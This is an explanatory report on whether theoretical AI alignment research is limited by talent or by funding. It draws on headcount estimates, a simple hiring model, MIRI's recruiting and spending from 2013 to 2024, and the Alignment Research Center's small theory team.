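# Talent limits on funding theoretical AI alignment research

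## The claim, and how a talent limit differs from a funding limit

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Most alignment researchers work on current systems. They train a model, look for bad behaviour, adjust the training and look again. A smaller group doubts that this cycle will keep working once AI systems become much more capable than the people checking them. These researchers pursue complete-solution agendas, which are research programmes that look for a theory or method to align AI systems of any capability.

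Three such agendas come up often. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how goal-directed reasoners work. It began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), also a Berkeley nonprofit, looks for mechanistic explanations, which are accounts of a neural network's computation good enough to predict its behaviour without running it on sample inputs. The learning-theoretic agenda, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy leads, aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The theory would cover both humans and AIs, so it could define what it means for the two to be aligned.

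People close to theoretical AI alignment research often tell donors that extra money would achieve little because so few people can advance the field. If they are right, a large grant would be mostly wasted, but if they are wrong, donors who believe them are withholding money from work that could use it.

### How many people do this work

The most recent headcounts come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the year to 30 November 2025. The review uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one.

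| Agenda | What its researchers are after | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's programme) | Mechanistic explanations of neural networks | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A theory of agents that covers humans and AIs | 3 |
| Tiling agents | Systems that can modify themselves and keep their goals | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of how different minds come to share concepts | 1–10 |
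| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process works given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Agent foundations | Formal accounts of agency, optimisation and decisions | no figure |
| Iterative alignment (for comparison) | Better behaviour from current models | over 500 |

The five theory agendas with headcount estimates have between 11 and 43 people in total. This total is rough because it leaves out agent foundations and may count some people twice, since Abram Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents. Arb Research also spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so "1–10" means little more than "a handful". Still, errors of that size would not close the gap with the roughly 500 people who tune current models.

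We can't tell from a small headcount whether talent or funding is the limit. An agenda might have three people because only three people in the world could do the work, or because nobody has paid for a fourth. Arb Research lists four funders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, for the learning-theoretic agenda, which has three FTEs. This helps a little, since it shows that the agenda has at least attracted funders' attention. But Arb Research does not collate grant sizes, and the four grants together may cover only three salaries.

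### The claim, and two reasons for it

The strongest version of the claim is that progress on a complete-solution agenda depends on a few people who combine strong mathematics with research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, definitions and approaches are worth pursuing. Nobody can give these people a list of tasks, because much of the work is deciding what the tasks should be. On this view, almost everyone who has both skills and wants to work on alignment already has a salary. Anyone else a funder could hire would add little and take up these few people's time, so past some point more money could even slow the work down.

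Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave two reasons for believing something like this in a comment thread where someone else had asked why MIRI could not simply turn money into "smart-person-hours" by paying smart people very well. *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, reprinted the thread.

One reason is that the value of research varies greatly between researchers. Kokotajlo guessed that the best people are 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, and that productivity falls tenfold at each step from there to the 90th, 85th and 80th percentiles. He thought people at the 75th percentile contribute nothing and those at the 70th do harm. By these figures, one of the best researchers would be worth 100,000 people at the 80th percentile. The multipliers are loose guesses. He ended the list with "Or something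 like that," offered no data, and did not say which population the percentiles describe.

How much extra funding raises output depends on how unevenly ability is spread among researchers. Suppose a researcher at the 95th percentile produces ten times as much as one at the 90th, and both earn the same salary. If a donor adds ten people from the 90th percentile to a team of ten from the 95th, the payroll doubles but output rises by only a tenth. An uneven spread can also be an argument for spending. If one person does the work of a hundred, paying that person ten times the normal salary is a bargain, provided the funder can tell who it is.

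That proviso leads to Kokotajlo's other reason, that work that is hard to measure is hard to buy. With an easy metric, a buyer can pay people to improve it and hardly needs to look at what they do. Without one, somebody has to read the report, check its facts and listen to the argument for why it matters. In alignment theory, the people able to do that are mostly the same few researchers whose time is already short, so each purchase also takes up hours of their time that a donor's money can't replace.

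Several commenters suggested ways around this. Daniel Kirmani proposed commissioning a lot of research, carefully reviewing a small random sample, and paying the sampled authors according to quality. This would save reviewers' time and might give authors a decent incentive. But because value is spread so unevenly, the sample could easily miss the best work. If one paper in a hundred carries most of the value, a reviewer who reads ten of the hundred will miss it nine times out of ten. Another commenter proposed prizes of $10 million for any result that a leading alignment researcher judged to be real progress. Prizes move the risk from the funder to the entrants, but somebody still has to read the entries.

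Kokotajlo also argued that people are not much motivated by money. If six-figure salaries attracted people with no prior interest in alignment, he reasoned, some of them would by now have extended MIRI's published results and asked for a job, but he had never heard of this happening. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people don't apply for jobs they haven't heard of. Others in the thread pointed out that MIRI was hardly advertising, and one reader was surprised to learn that anyone paid six figures for such work. Kokotajlo was sure that the shortage was real but said he did not understand its causes.

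### A small model of hiring

Work is talent-limited when one more suitable researcher would add much more than the money needed to pay them. It is funding-limited when suitable people or projects are available and go unpaid. A simple formula helps to keep the two apart. In a given year an organisation can hire no more people than it can afford, no more than clear its bar, and no more than its senior staff can look after:

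new hires = min(budget ÷ cost per researcher, candidates above the bar, supervision capacity)

"Min" means the smallest of the three numbers. Supervision capacity is the number of newer researchers that existing senior researchers can guide and assess.

Suppose a theory group has $10 million for the year and each researcher costs $400,000. The budget would cover 25 hires, but only eight candidates meet the group's hiring standard, and its two senior researchers can guide only three people each. The group therefore hires six people, spends $2.4 million and has $7.6 million left.

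| Invented case | Budget covers | Candidates | Supervision capacity | Hires | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, two seniors | 25 | 8 | 6 | 6 | $2.4 million |
| $20 million, two seniors | 50 | 8 | 6 | 6 | $2.4 million |
| $10 million, three seniors | 25 | 8 | 9 | 8 | $3.2 million |
| $2 million, two seniors | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | $2 million |

Doubling the budget would add no hires. A third senior researcher would raise supervision capacity to nine, so the number of candidates would become the limit, and the group would hire all eight for $3.2 million, not counting the new senior's pay. A fourth senior would add no more hires. On $2 million, the same group is funding-limited, because it could supervise one more qualified candidate but cannot pay them. Whether an organisation has a talent limit therefore depends partly on how much money it already has. The useful measure for a donor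 is absorptive capacity, which is how much extra money an organisation or field can spend in a given time before the value of the spending falls sharply. For the invented group on $2 million, it is $400,000 a year, the cost of one more hire.

The phrase "talent-limited" also covers two different shortages, one of candidates and one of people who can guide them. With two seniors in place, the group has no use for a ninth good candidate who needs guidance, but one more person able to guide others would make room for two hires. A funder who hears "we cannot find people" and pays for a beginners' course may be adding to a supply of candidates that was already large enough. The supervision shortage could also end with time. If all six recruits could guide three people each after some years, the group would have eight seniors and room for 24 newcomers.

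The formula makes two serious simplifications. It counts hires as if they were all equally valuable, which Kokotajlo denies. It also treats the three numbers as fixed, though money can change all of them.

### Is "talent or funding" a false choice?

The second of those simplifications is central to an objection that Nate Soares raised in 2015 or 2016, while he was running MIRI. He made it in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected under his username in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, posted on the same forum in June 2015, he said he had become MIRI's executive director the week before.

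Soares called the choice between "talent constrained" and "funding constrained" incorrect and possibly harmful. He asked whether MIRI would be short of talent or of money if it offered $50,000 a year for a world-class researcher and found none. MIRI was paying more than that by then, though it had not been the year before, and its salaries were still far below industry's. Beyond raising pay, he listed ways he could find more researchers if he knew the money would be there: hold seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, hire recruiters who know the technical work well, set up a programme for visiting professors and postdocs, and start a team with a different approach that would suit different people. All of these need reliable funding, because nobody can responsibly start a multi-year recruiting programme on one good fundraising season.

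So8res accepted that MIRI at that moment had more trouble finding excellent mathematicians who cared about its approach than raising funds, but he argued that more money would make that trouble much easier to fix. When somebody asked in 2016 whether MIRI would hire a senior mathematician to oversee postdocs, he replied that supervision did not look like a key bottleneck, and that the intuitions he was looking for did not seem to correlate with seniority. In the formula's terms, the small number at MIRI was the count of candidates, which he believed money could raise.

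Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, whose distinction Soares was attacking, largely conceded, agreeing that there is a spectrum and that many cases are limited by both talent and funding. 80,000 Hours had used the distinction in 2015 to separate causes where more money buys progress from causes where the hard part is finding people with a particular skill. A 2020 blog post, *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, quotes that definition and a stock example of an organisation with $5 million a year that has been recruiting for a year and found nobody suitable. The post also quotes a reader's complaint that such examples leave out the salary, which the reader compared to saying there are no onions when there are none at ten rupees a kilo.

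This seems right as far as it goes, and it turns a yes-or-no question into one about price. If the invented group with three seniors raises its cost per researcher from $400,000 to $500,000, the number of extra candidates depends on supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by one per cent. Economists have estimated this for scientists in other fields. With an elasticity of one, raising pay by a quarter increases the number of candidates by a quarter, from eight to ten. The three seniors can guide nine, so the group hires nine instead of eight. Its wage bill rises from $3.2 million to $4.5 million because everyone gets the higher rate, so the one additional researcher costs $1.3 million. With only two seniors, the raise would not have added any researchers.

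So Soares's objection defeats the claim that money can do nothing, but not the milder claim that money buys researchers slowly and at a high price. Anyone who defends the milder claim should give donors some idea of that price.

### Who sets the bar

The other objection is that the count of candidates may be wrong, because the people who report that few qualify also decide what qualifying means. Soares described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone with their own big-picture view of what aligned AI requires, a view that "holds up well under scrutiny", and the people scrutinising it would be those already at MIRI. If their judgement is good, a count of eight qualified candidates is accurate. If they partly select for agreement with their own views, the true number may be much larger, and the group is turning away talent it believes is scarce.

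An agreed test of progress would settle this, but the field has none. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran into this problem when it reviewed MIRI's research in 2016. It asked Soares, the head of MIRI, to name what MIRI considered its four most important results of 2015, and outside experts reviewed papers on three of them. Soares later recalled warning Open Philanthropy that he saw only an 8 per cent chance that the reviewers would think one of these results "good" on its own, and a 20 per cent chance for another.

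Gregory Lewis, a critic on the forum, pointed out that Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey had previously worked with MIRI and had spent more than 100 hours trying to understand the value of its research. If Dewey was still unconvinced, Lewis argued, the most likely explanation was that the research was not very good, and blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares replied that he had explained himself badly, that the papers were poorly suited to a stand-alone review, and that the background to the research would fill several university courses for which nobody had yet written a textbook.

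The episode shows that two sets of capable people could study the same papers at length and reach no common verdict, which is a reason to doubt any confident estimate of how many people "can do" this work. It does not show which group was right. Outsiders have underrated young fields before, and small groups have overrated themselves at least as often. The disagreement is also a problem for Kokotajlo's argument. He thinks that research is hard to buy because there is no good measure of it, but the lack of a measure is equally a reason to doubt anyone's estimate of who the productive researchers are.

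### What money might do

Arguments of this kind have limited value without specific cases. Money might help a complete-solution agenda in four ways, each affecting a different part of the hiring formula.

A funder might raise pay to draw able people away from universities, finance or AI companies. The return on that spending depends on how many more people the higher pay attracts and whether they have research taste.

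Training takes years to produce candidates. It uses supervisors' time from the first day and adds supervisors only if some trainees become able to guide others.

A funder can also search for people who can already do the research, through recruiters, direct offers to well-known mathematicians, or open calls for proposals. These people may need little guidance, but someone has to assess them, which is the burden Kokotajlo had in mind.

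Finally, funders might pay for AI labour in place of human labour. Resolution, an organisation that received a $160 million grant in 2026, plans to spend money on AI research labour as well as on theorists. AI labour would avoid the shortage of candidates, but people would still have to judge the quality of its output unless AI systems could do that too.

In each case, the relevant figure is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference a grant or programme made to what would have happened anyway. If a programme trains ten alignment theorists and seven of them would have entered the field without it, its counterfactual effect is three. Organisations usually publish the total number trained, which in this example is ten.

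## MIRI: hiring for agent foundations, 2013 to 2024

MIRI tried to hire alignment theorists for more than a decade, at first with little money and later with millions of dollars in reserve. Its records therefore give some idea of what changes when a theory group gets more money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in the problem and focused on agent foundations from 2013. Its first research agenda followed in 2014.

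MIRI's research team was small and grew in bursts. At one point in the mid-2010s it doubled, and MIRI then stopped looking for researchers for six months. In 2016, MIRI planned to grow to 13 to 17 researchers in the medium term, and two people, including Abram Demski, had just agreed to join.

Pay was low. The commenter Vaniver, who started working at MIRI that year, recalled that MIRI asked recruits how much they needed for money not to be an issue, then decided whether to pay it. Vaniver gave one figure that would have left $1,000 a month after costs and another, three times as high, that would have matched a data scientist's income in Austin, Texas. Vaniver hinted that MIRI preferred the lower figure.

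### Money and headcount

Donations to MIRI rose sharply in 2017. Cryptocurrency prices peaked that December, and 42 per cent of what MIRI received that year came in cryptocurrency. Its annual fundraiser passed the last target before the year ended (MIRI 2017). MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017 and $5.1 million in 2018, and spent about $5.9 million in total over the two years.

The table's figures come from MIRI (2018) and MIRI (2019) for the years of growth, MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) for actual spending in 2018, and MIRI (2024) for later spending.

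| Year | Spending | Reserves at year end | Research staff at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.1 million | no figure | about 11 |
| 2018 | $3.75 million | about 1.5 years | about 14 |
| 2019 | about $6 million | 1.25–1.5 years (target) | 19 |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | no figure | no figure (all staff at their peak) |
| 2021 | $5.4–7.7 million | no figure | agent foundations team unchanged |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | no figure | agent foundations team unchanged |
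| 2023 | $5.4–7.7 million | no figure | no figure |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | $16 million, just over 2 years | agent foundations team gone |

The headcounts for 2017 and 2018 are the 2019 total minus later hires, so they could be off by one or two. The reserve target for 2019 assumed that the winter fundraiser would bring in $1 million. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that it raised $601,120, and the shortfall equaled about three weeks' spending.

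Between 2017 and 2019, MIRI's annual spending rose by $3.9 million and its research team grew by eight people, which works out to about $490,000 a year for each added researcher. This overstates the cost of a hire, because the increase also covered raises, operations staff and an office. It is still a rough estimate of that cost, a question Soares's critics and defenders left open.

MIRI could also spend unexpected money quickly. It had planned to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and spent nearly $1 million more, including about $300,000 on the office, $170,000 on internships and an unstated sum on recruiting workshops. By November 2018 it still held about $7 million in reserves, enough to cover a year and a half at its next budget, so a lack of money can't explain why the team stayed small after that.

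### Research that engineers could do

Most of the growth came from a second research programme, which MIRI began in 2017 and ran alongside agent foundations. Developers train today's neural networks by gradient descent, making many small automatic adjustments that reduce a measure of error. The resulting networks work, but their reasoning is hard to follow. MIRI wanted a different way to build capable systems, so that people could understand them from the start. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

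The new programme changed whom MIRI could use. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". Now it wanted programmers as good as Google's best and did not ask for a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience. MIRI had also required new people to match its research taste very closely. Soares thought it could relax this requirement somewhat, because the new work gave clearer signs of what to do next.

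MIRI increased the number of candidates above its hiring bar by changing its research rather than raising pay. It found that a group with money could partly choose a research programme to suit the people available, whereas models of hiring usually treat the research as fixed.

MIRI also gave raises to some existing staff, whom it had been paying well below market rates. Vaniver estimated that new engineers earned $100,000 to $200,000, perhaps 60 per cent of what a company like Facebook would have offered. MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, and said its donors' generosity had made such senior hires possible.

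MIRI aimed to hire about ten new research staff in 2018 and 2019. It hired eight, one of them on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020. Three of the four recruits it introduced at the end of 2019 had worked as software engineers or at a data science company. MIRI said in 2018 that hiring for agent foundations was continuing "at a much slower pace". So the eight hires show that funding was enough to recruit capable engineers, but they are weak evidence about whether it was enough to recruit theorists.

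The programme then failed. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff left because the new direction no longer suited their skills. With three years of good funding, MIRI had hired most of the team it wanted, but the team hadn't produced the results it was hired for. Since Soares could not say why, a donor can't infer from the failure whether better researchers would have succeeded.

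### How recruits reached MIRI

Mathematicians mostly came to MIRI through the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a retreat of about two and a half weeks run with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Participants studied CFAR's methods, heard an overview of how MIRI saw the alignment problem, and spent several days doing research with MIRI staff. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) announced the fifth yearly round.

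The number of mathematicians and programmers applying to the programme rose much faster than the number of places. It drew 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, when it was more mathematical. MIRI called the 2018 pool extremely strong. These figures don't show how many applicants could have advanced agent foundations, and MIRI never published a count of the fellows it hired.

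MIRI recruited programmers through the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which it ran with CFAR. Each lasted four and a half days and was free to participants, including travel. MIRI held eight in 2018 and eight in 2019, and planned ten for 2020. MIRI told donors that by the end of 2019, most of its hires and job trials came from these workshops.

MIRI described what each route had produced in 2018:

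| Route | Scale in 2018 | Result by spring 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer fellows | 30 places | no hiring figure |
| Computer scientist workshops | 8 workshops, attendance not published | 1 full-time hire, 4 interns, about 10 good prospects |
| Research internships | 9 interns, about 2.5 months each, about $170,000 | formal offers to 2 |
| Retraining grants | 2 people, $54,000 | 1 joined another organisation, the Partnership on AI |

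People often took a year or more to move from a workshop to a job, so the count of one hire from eight workshops may understate their effect. Evan Hubinger, for example, had been an intern before he joined in 2019. Some other participants joined other safety organisations, which helped the field but not MIRI. Funders were satisfied enough to pay for more. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, part of it for the summer programme, the workshops and internships.

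The process could be awkward for candidates. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur described flying from France to California at MIRI's expense, doing a paid two-day programming project and then attending a workshop. In one exercise there, as he understood it, participants were supposed to be as honest as possible about their feelings, in front of people who were deciding whether to hire him. MIRI turned him down half a week later.

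Buck Shlegeris, MIRI's main recruiter, replied that Arthur was smart, a good programmer, and had done well on the project. Shlegeris had guessed that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in right away, and the workshop confirmed it. MIRI was willing to spend money on an unlikely candidate, but it turned down an able programmer because he lacked background he could have learned. A group with more time to teach might have taken him.

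### The dispute over the hiring page

Theorists had a longer route to being hired. In 2018 MIRI advised anyone interested in agent foundations to talk with its researchers on LessWrong or join a MIRIx group, a local club that studied MIRI's research problems. It then mostly hired people its staff already knew from LessWrong, MIRIx groups, visits or the summer programme. By 2022 MIRI recommended this path on its job page for research fellows, advising applicants to attend at least one research workshop, go to several meetings of the nearest MIRIx group, and post new ideas online.

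Outsiders who read the page that year thought it was absurd, and *Have You Tried Hiring People?* reprinted their complaints. A commenter called Melvin asked why MIRI put hurdles in front of people who could easily find jobs paying $500,000 a year. Another, Froolow, thought the page resembled the pitch for a timeshare or a pyramid scheme. Froolow spent ten minutes looking for a workshop to attend, and the latest one listed was from 2018. The UK had two MIRIx groups, and many countries had none within reach. Others in the thread wanted MIRI to pay the mathematician Terence Tao, whose office was a six-hour drive from the nearest group. Froolow also objected that employers normally pay for new ideas.

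The suggested remedy was to use a headhunting firm, which might charge $50,000 to $100,000 per hire. That would have been a modest addition to the $490,000 a year that each extra researcher had cost MIRI. Secrecy may also have deterred applicants, because MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research in 2018 and they could not see much of the work they would be joining.

Kokotajlo replied that MIRI had plenty of money and was desperate for more useful research. He had heard that Open Philanthropy once tried something like recruiting on LinkedIn and that it failed, and he guessed that MIRI had tried similar things. He also recalled that MIRI had paid strong academics to engage with its work. He made clear that all of this was second-hand. He also argued more generally that small start-ups could never beat rich corporations if money reliably bought talent, which is a fair point about money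 but not a defense of the job page.

The workshops were free and Shlegeris paid people for trial work, so Froolow was wrong to suspect that candidates might have to pay their own way. But a reader of the job page would not have known this, and good candidates with other offers had little reason to find out.

Two posts about software engineering jobs at MIRI show how it lost track of applicants. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022), an applicant describes applying in February 2020 and taking an online test in March. MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic allowed it to hire again, but never did. *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work*, probably by the same person, adds that the applicant had impressed Shlegeris by working through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for checking proofs. The applicant later tried again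 and got an automatic reply from Shlegeris, who had already left, although the job advertisements were still up.

Some of the criticism applied to MIRI as it was before 2020, when it gave up on its engineering programme. MIRI also said on the page that it was hiring less than in recent years. So the critics in the thread identified real faults in the hiring process, but they didn't show that better recruiting in 2022 would have enlarged the team.

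### Weak management

Vaniver, one of three employees who had been more or less responsible for recruiting, gave a more informed explanation the same year. Vaniver had handled candidates for agent foundations, and thought MIRI only half-heartedly pursued people who would come for the salary, mainly because its management was weak. MIRI couldn't direct many people, so it looked for those who would find useful work for themselves. Someone who came for $1 million a year might instead try to get more money out of MIRI's funders. Vaniver thought a different kind of organisation from MIRI could learn to make good use of such people.

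MIRI wanted to hire a "living library" of machine learning, a person who would master the field and answer colleagues' questions. Anyone who succeeded could then leave for a much better-paid job elsewhere. MIRI tried out more than one candidate and hired nobody.

Vaniver also thought that MIRI had no great recruiters. Shlegeris was the best it had, but he was also good at research, so he never recruited full time. Vaniver estimated that Shlegeris put about a year of work into hiring, and that the people he brought in did about a year of work for MIRI. If so, recruiting engineers roughly broke even in staff time, before counting salaries. The third reason was that large donations arrived late in MIRI's history.

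This account and Soares's 2016 statement that supervision did not look like a key bottleneck can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. If a group can't manage anyone and therefore accepts only people who need no managing, nobody on its staff will be waiting for guidance, so supervision will not look scarce. The group will just find that very few candidates are good enough. A shortage of managers can therefore appear in the records as a shortage of talent, and the number of "candidates above the bar" in the formula depends partly on supervision capacity.

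A donor could therefore have helped by paying for managers, if MIRI had been able to find them. MIRI tried to find one in 2021 through the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered a bounty of more than $1 million for collecting stories annotated with the reasoning behind them. The project was partly meant to attract someone who could build an organisation to do the work. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the project had closed.

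### Were able people rare?

Around 2022 a MIRI staff member listed the two kinds of people MIRI wanted to hire. The top priority by far was people who could generate promising new ideas about alignment, and experience suggested that they were rare. The other kind was executives who could understand one of Yudkowsky's ideas and run a large project with little help from him. MIRI directed most other engineers to Redwood Research, a nearby alignment group that had more use for them.

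The same employee wrote that MIRI would think it crazy not to fund anyone, inside MIRI or elsewhere, whose ideas had even a shred of hope. If MIRI kept to this policy, almost no one with good ideas, by its own standards, was unfunded, and the field was limited by talent. This is consistent with the slow hiring of 2018, when MIRI had about $7 million in reserve and 170 applicants for its summer programme but few new theorists.

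MIRI again judged who qualified, and it judged strictly because its leaders were pessimistic about most alignment proposals, including popular ones from outside MIRI. In a reply to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, one commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them had similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who searched for the ether for decades because they all took absolute rest for granted. On this view, the field needed more people who thought differently, but they were the most likely to be rejected if MIRI selected for agreement with its own views.

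A sample of 10 to 20 is too small to tell whether few people can do such work or few have tried. MIRI's experience supports the weaker claim that it was very hard to find people who already shared its outlook, needed no manager and had original ideas. Each condition shrinks the pool, but only having original ideas is clearly a matter of talent.

### Giving up on the research

Slow progress eventually mattered more than any of this. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, forecast MIRI's published progress for 2018 in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. He predicted no score above 3. Progress fell below his forecast in three areas and matched it in two. He did not intend the scores to measure all of MIRI's work, because it kept more of its research private than he had expected.

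After the engineering programme failed, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. It supported agent foundations on a small scale and kept the team the same size. MIRI wrote in a footnote that it "didn't put any effort into trying to expand the team". The team's size in those two years is therefore not evidence of a talent shortage. MIRI was not short of money either. It had received about $6.4 million in 2020, and MIRI (2020) said that its funding situation was good and that it would not hold a fundraiser that winter.

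The recruiting workshops stopped as well. Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a MIRI board member, said in 2021 that the pandemic was only part of the reason. MIRI had paid for the workshops and lent its researchers to them to recruit people for particular programmes, which it had since ended.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a member of staff, disagreed in the same document. She thought that MIRI had a greater long-run advantage in research, and that its experience with agent foundations could help in writing safety standards.

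Five months later MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about its chances of producing significant results in the time available. Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work". When a reader asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor the team, an employee answered that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee still thought it was good that the research existed.

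The three explanations for the small team therefore fit different years. Up to 2019, few people met MIRI's standard, and weak management made the standard stricter than the research alone required. Poor recruiting did its clearest damage in 2020, when applicants who had passed tests heard nothing more, though the jobs they wanted were about to disappear anyway. From 2021 the decisive cause was that MIRI's leaders had lost hope. A lack of talent may have contributed to this, since a team with more people of Garrabrant's ability might have moved faster and kept its sponsors' confidence. But MIRI had stopped looking for people, which it would not have done if it had still believed in the research and only lacked researchers.

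### Abram Demski looks for money

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs had taken up more of it since. None of the applications had yet produced funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly the same research, and he planned to. His main subject was tiling, the question of when an agent that can modify itself will keep properties such as safety. He hoped to work more openly than before, because he thought secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by cutting it off from feedback.

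In the meantime he opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pledge a monthly sum. The highest level was initially $50. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at that level to make up a salary, and others urged him to ask for more. He added a $500 level, and someone quickly took it. Another suggestion was a level of $10,000 a month, enough to pay for a full-time alignment researcher and equal to 200 supporters at $50 each.

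Demski's work met the definition of funding-limited that August. He had about eight years' experience at MIRI and needed no training or supervisor, but nobody was paying him. The usual reasons why money can't buy theoretical research did not apply, since a donor with $120,000 could have funded a year of his work immediately. MIRI reported ending that year with $16 million in reserves, so a year of his research would have cost less than 1 per cent of them, but MIRI had other plans for the money.

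Two things weaken the case. Grants take time, so a month without one doesn't mean other funders had refused. The team was also hard to fund as a group. Someone helping its members find a legal sponsor reported that they had not settled on a leader or a common agenda, though sponsorship would probably work out for most of them as individuals. In July 2024, a large donor could have paid several researchers individually but would have had no organisation to fund.

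A funding gap like this can also close without any particular donor. Demski was still working on tiling and agent foundations in 2025, according to Arb Research's review, and some of the former team regrouped at Resolution in 2026. An early grant would therefore have added less than a full year of research. It would have saved Demski the weeks he spent on applications, but not the months he had already lost because of MIRI's decision.

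## The Alignment Research Center: slow growth of a small theory team

Paul Christiano founded ARC, a Berkeley nonprofit, in 2021 after leading alignment research at OpenAI. ARC was trying to build a theory team while MIRI, also a Berkeley nonprofit, was losing faith in its own. ARC offered high salaries from its first hiring rounds and had a clear way to apply, but it still had only five full-time theorists at the start of 2026.

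### The size of the team

In early 2022 ARC had two researchers, Christiano and Mark Xu. *ARC is hiring!* said that ARC wanted one or two more that season and hoped to grow significantly over the next few years. Jacob Hilton had joined by mid-2023, when *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* announced another hiring round. ARC paused hiring in January 2024 and expected to reopen in the second half of the year. The Alignment Research Center's team page shows its staffing two years later.

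| Date | Permanent or full-time theorists | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2: Christiano, Xu | none listed |
| Mid-2023 | 3: Christiano, Xu, Hilton | 0–3 temporary |
| January 2026 | 5: Hilton, Eric Neyman, Victor Lecomte, George Robinson, Wilson Wu | 4 collaborators |

These counts exclude ARC Evals, a separate team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR (METR, *Paul Christiano*). The team's growth is not evidence about the supply of theorists.

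Hilton is the only person who was a permanent theorist in both 2023 and 2026. Christiano left in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (NIST, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*), and Xu became a collaborator. ARC therefore gained four full-time researchers and lost two in about two and a half years. That is about 1.6 arrivals a year and a net gain of less than one a year. MIRI grew much faster between 2017 and 2019, though mostly by adding engineers.

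ARC's collaborators included Xu, the physicist Michael Winer and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Counting them makes the team look larger than five, but how much larger depends on the hours they worked, which ARC does not publish.

### What the research asks of people

ARC looks for mechanistic explanations in a network's weights, the numbers that training has set. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) described the plan in four steps. Researchers would detect structure as the network acquires it during training, use that structure to improve an estimate of the network's behaviour, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the network to lower that probability. The method would have to work even if no test had ever produced a catastrophe.

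A physicist who visited for two weeks in late 2025 gave a short example in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, and an analysis of its weights shows that each holds on fewer than one input in 10 billion. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is below

10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

Nobody could check such a small figure by running the network, because it would take more than 10³⁰ runs.

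Multiplying the three probabilities is easy, but the researcher must first find the conditions, put a limit on the probability of each, and justify treating them as independent. If the third condition holds whenever the first two do, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻²⁰, which is 10 billion times the estimate. A good mathematician can learn to prove limits of this kind, but choosing conditions that matter for alignment also takes research taste.

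ARC has made its problems easier to hand to newcomers. In 2022 it looked for people who could invent algorithms and find cases that broke them, preferably people who had already thought a lot about alignment. By 2023 its research had led to specific problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so it particularly wanted people trained in those subjects, whether or not they had worked on alignment. The visiting physicist was struck by how concrete the problems were. ARC gave him small projects that suited his background in statistical physics, and he spent his days arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

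Like MIRI, ARC widened its pool of candidates by changing its research, turning loose questions about alignment into mathematical ones. This took years of its senior researchers' time but didn't require higher pay.

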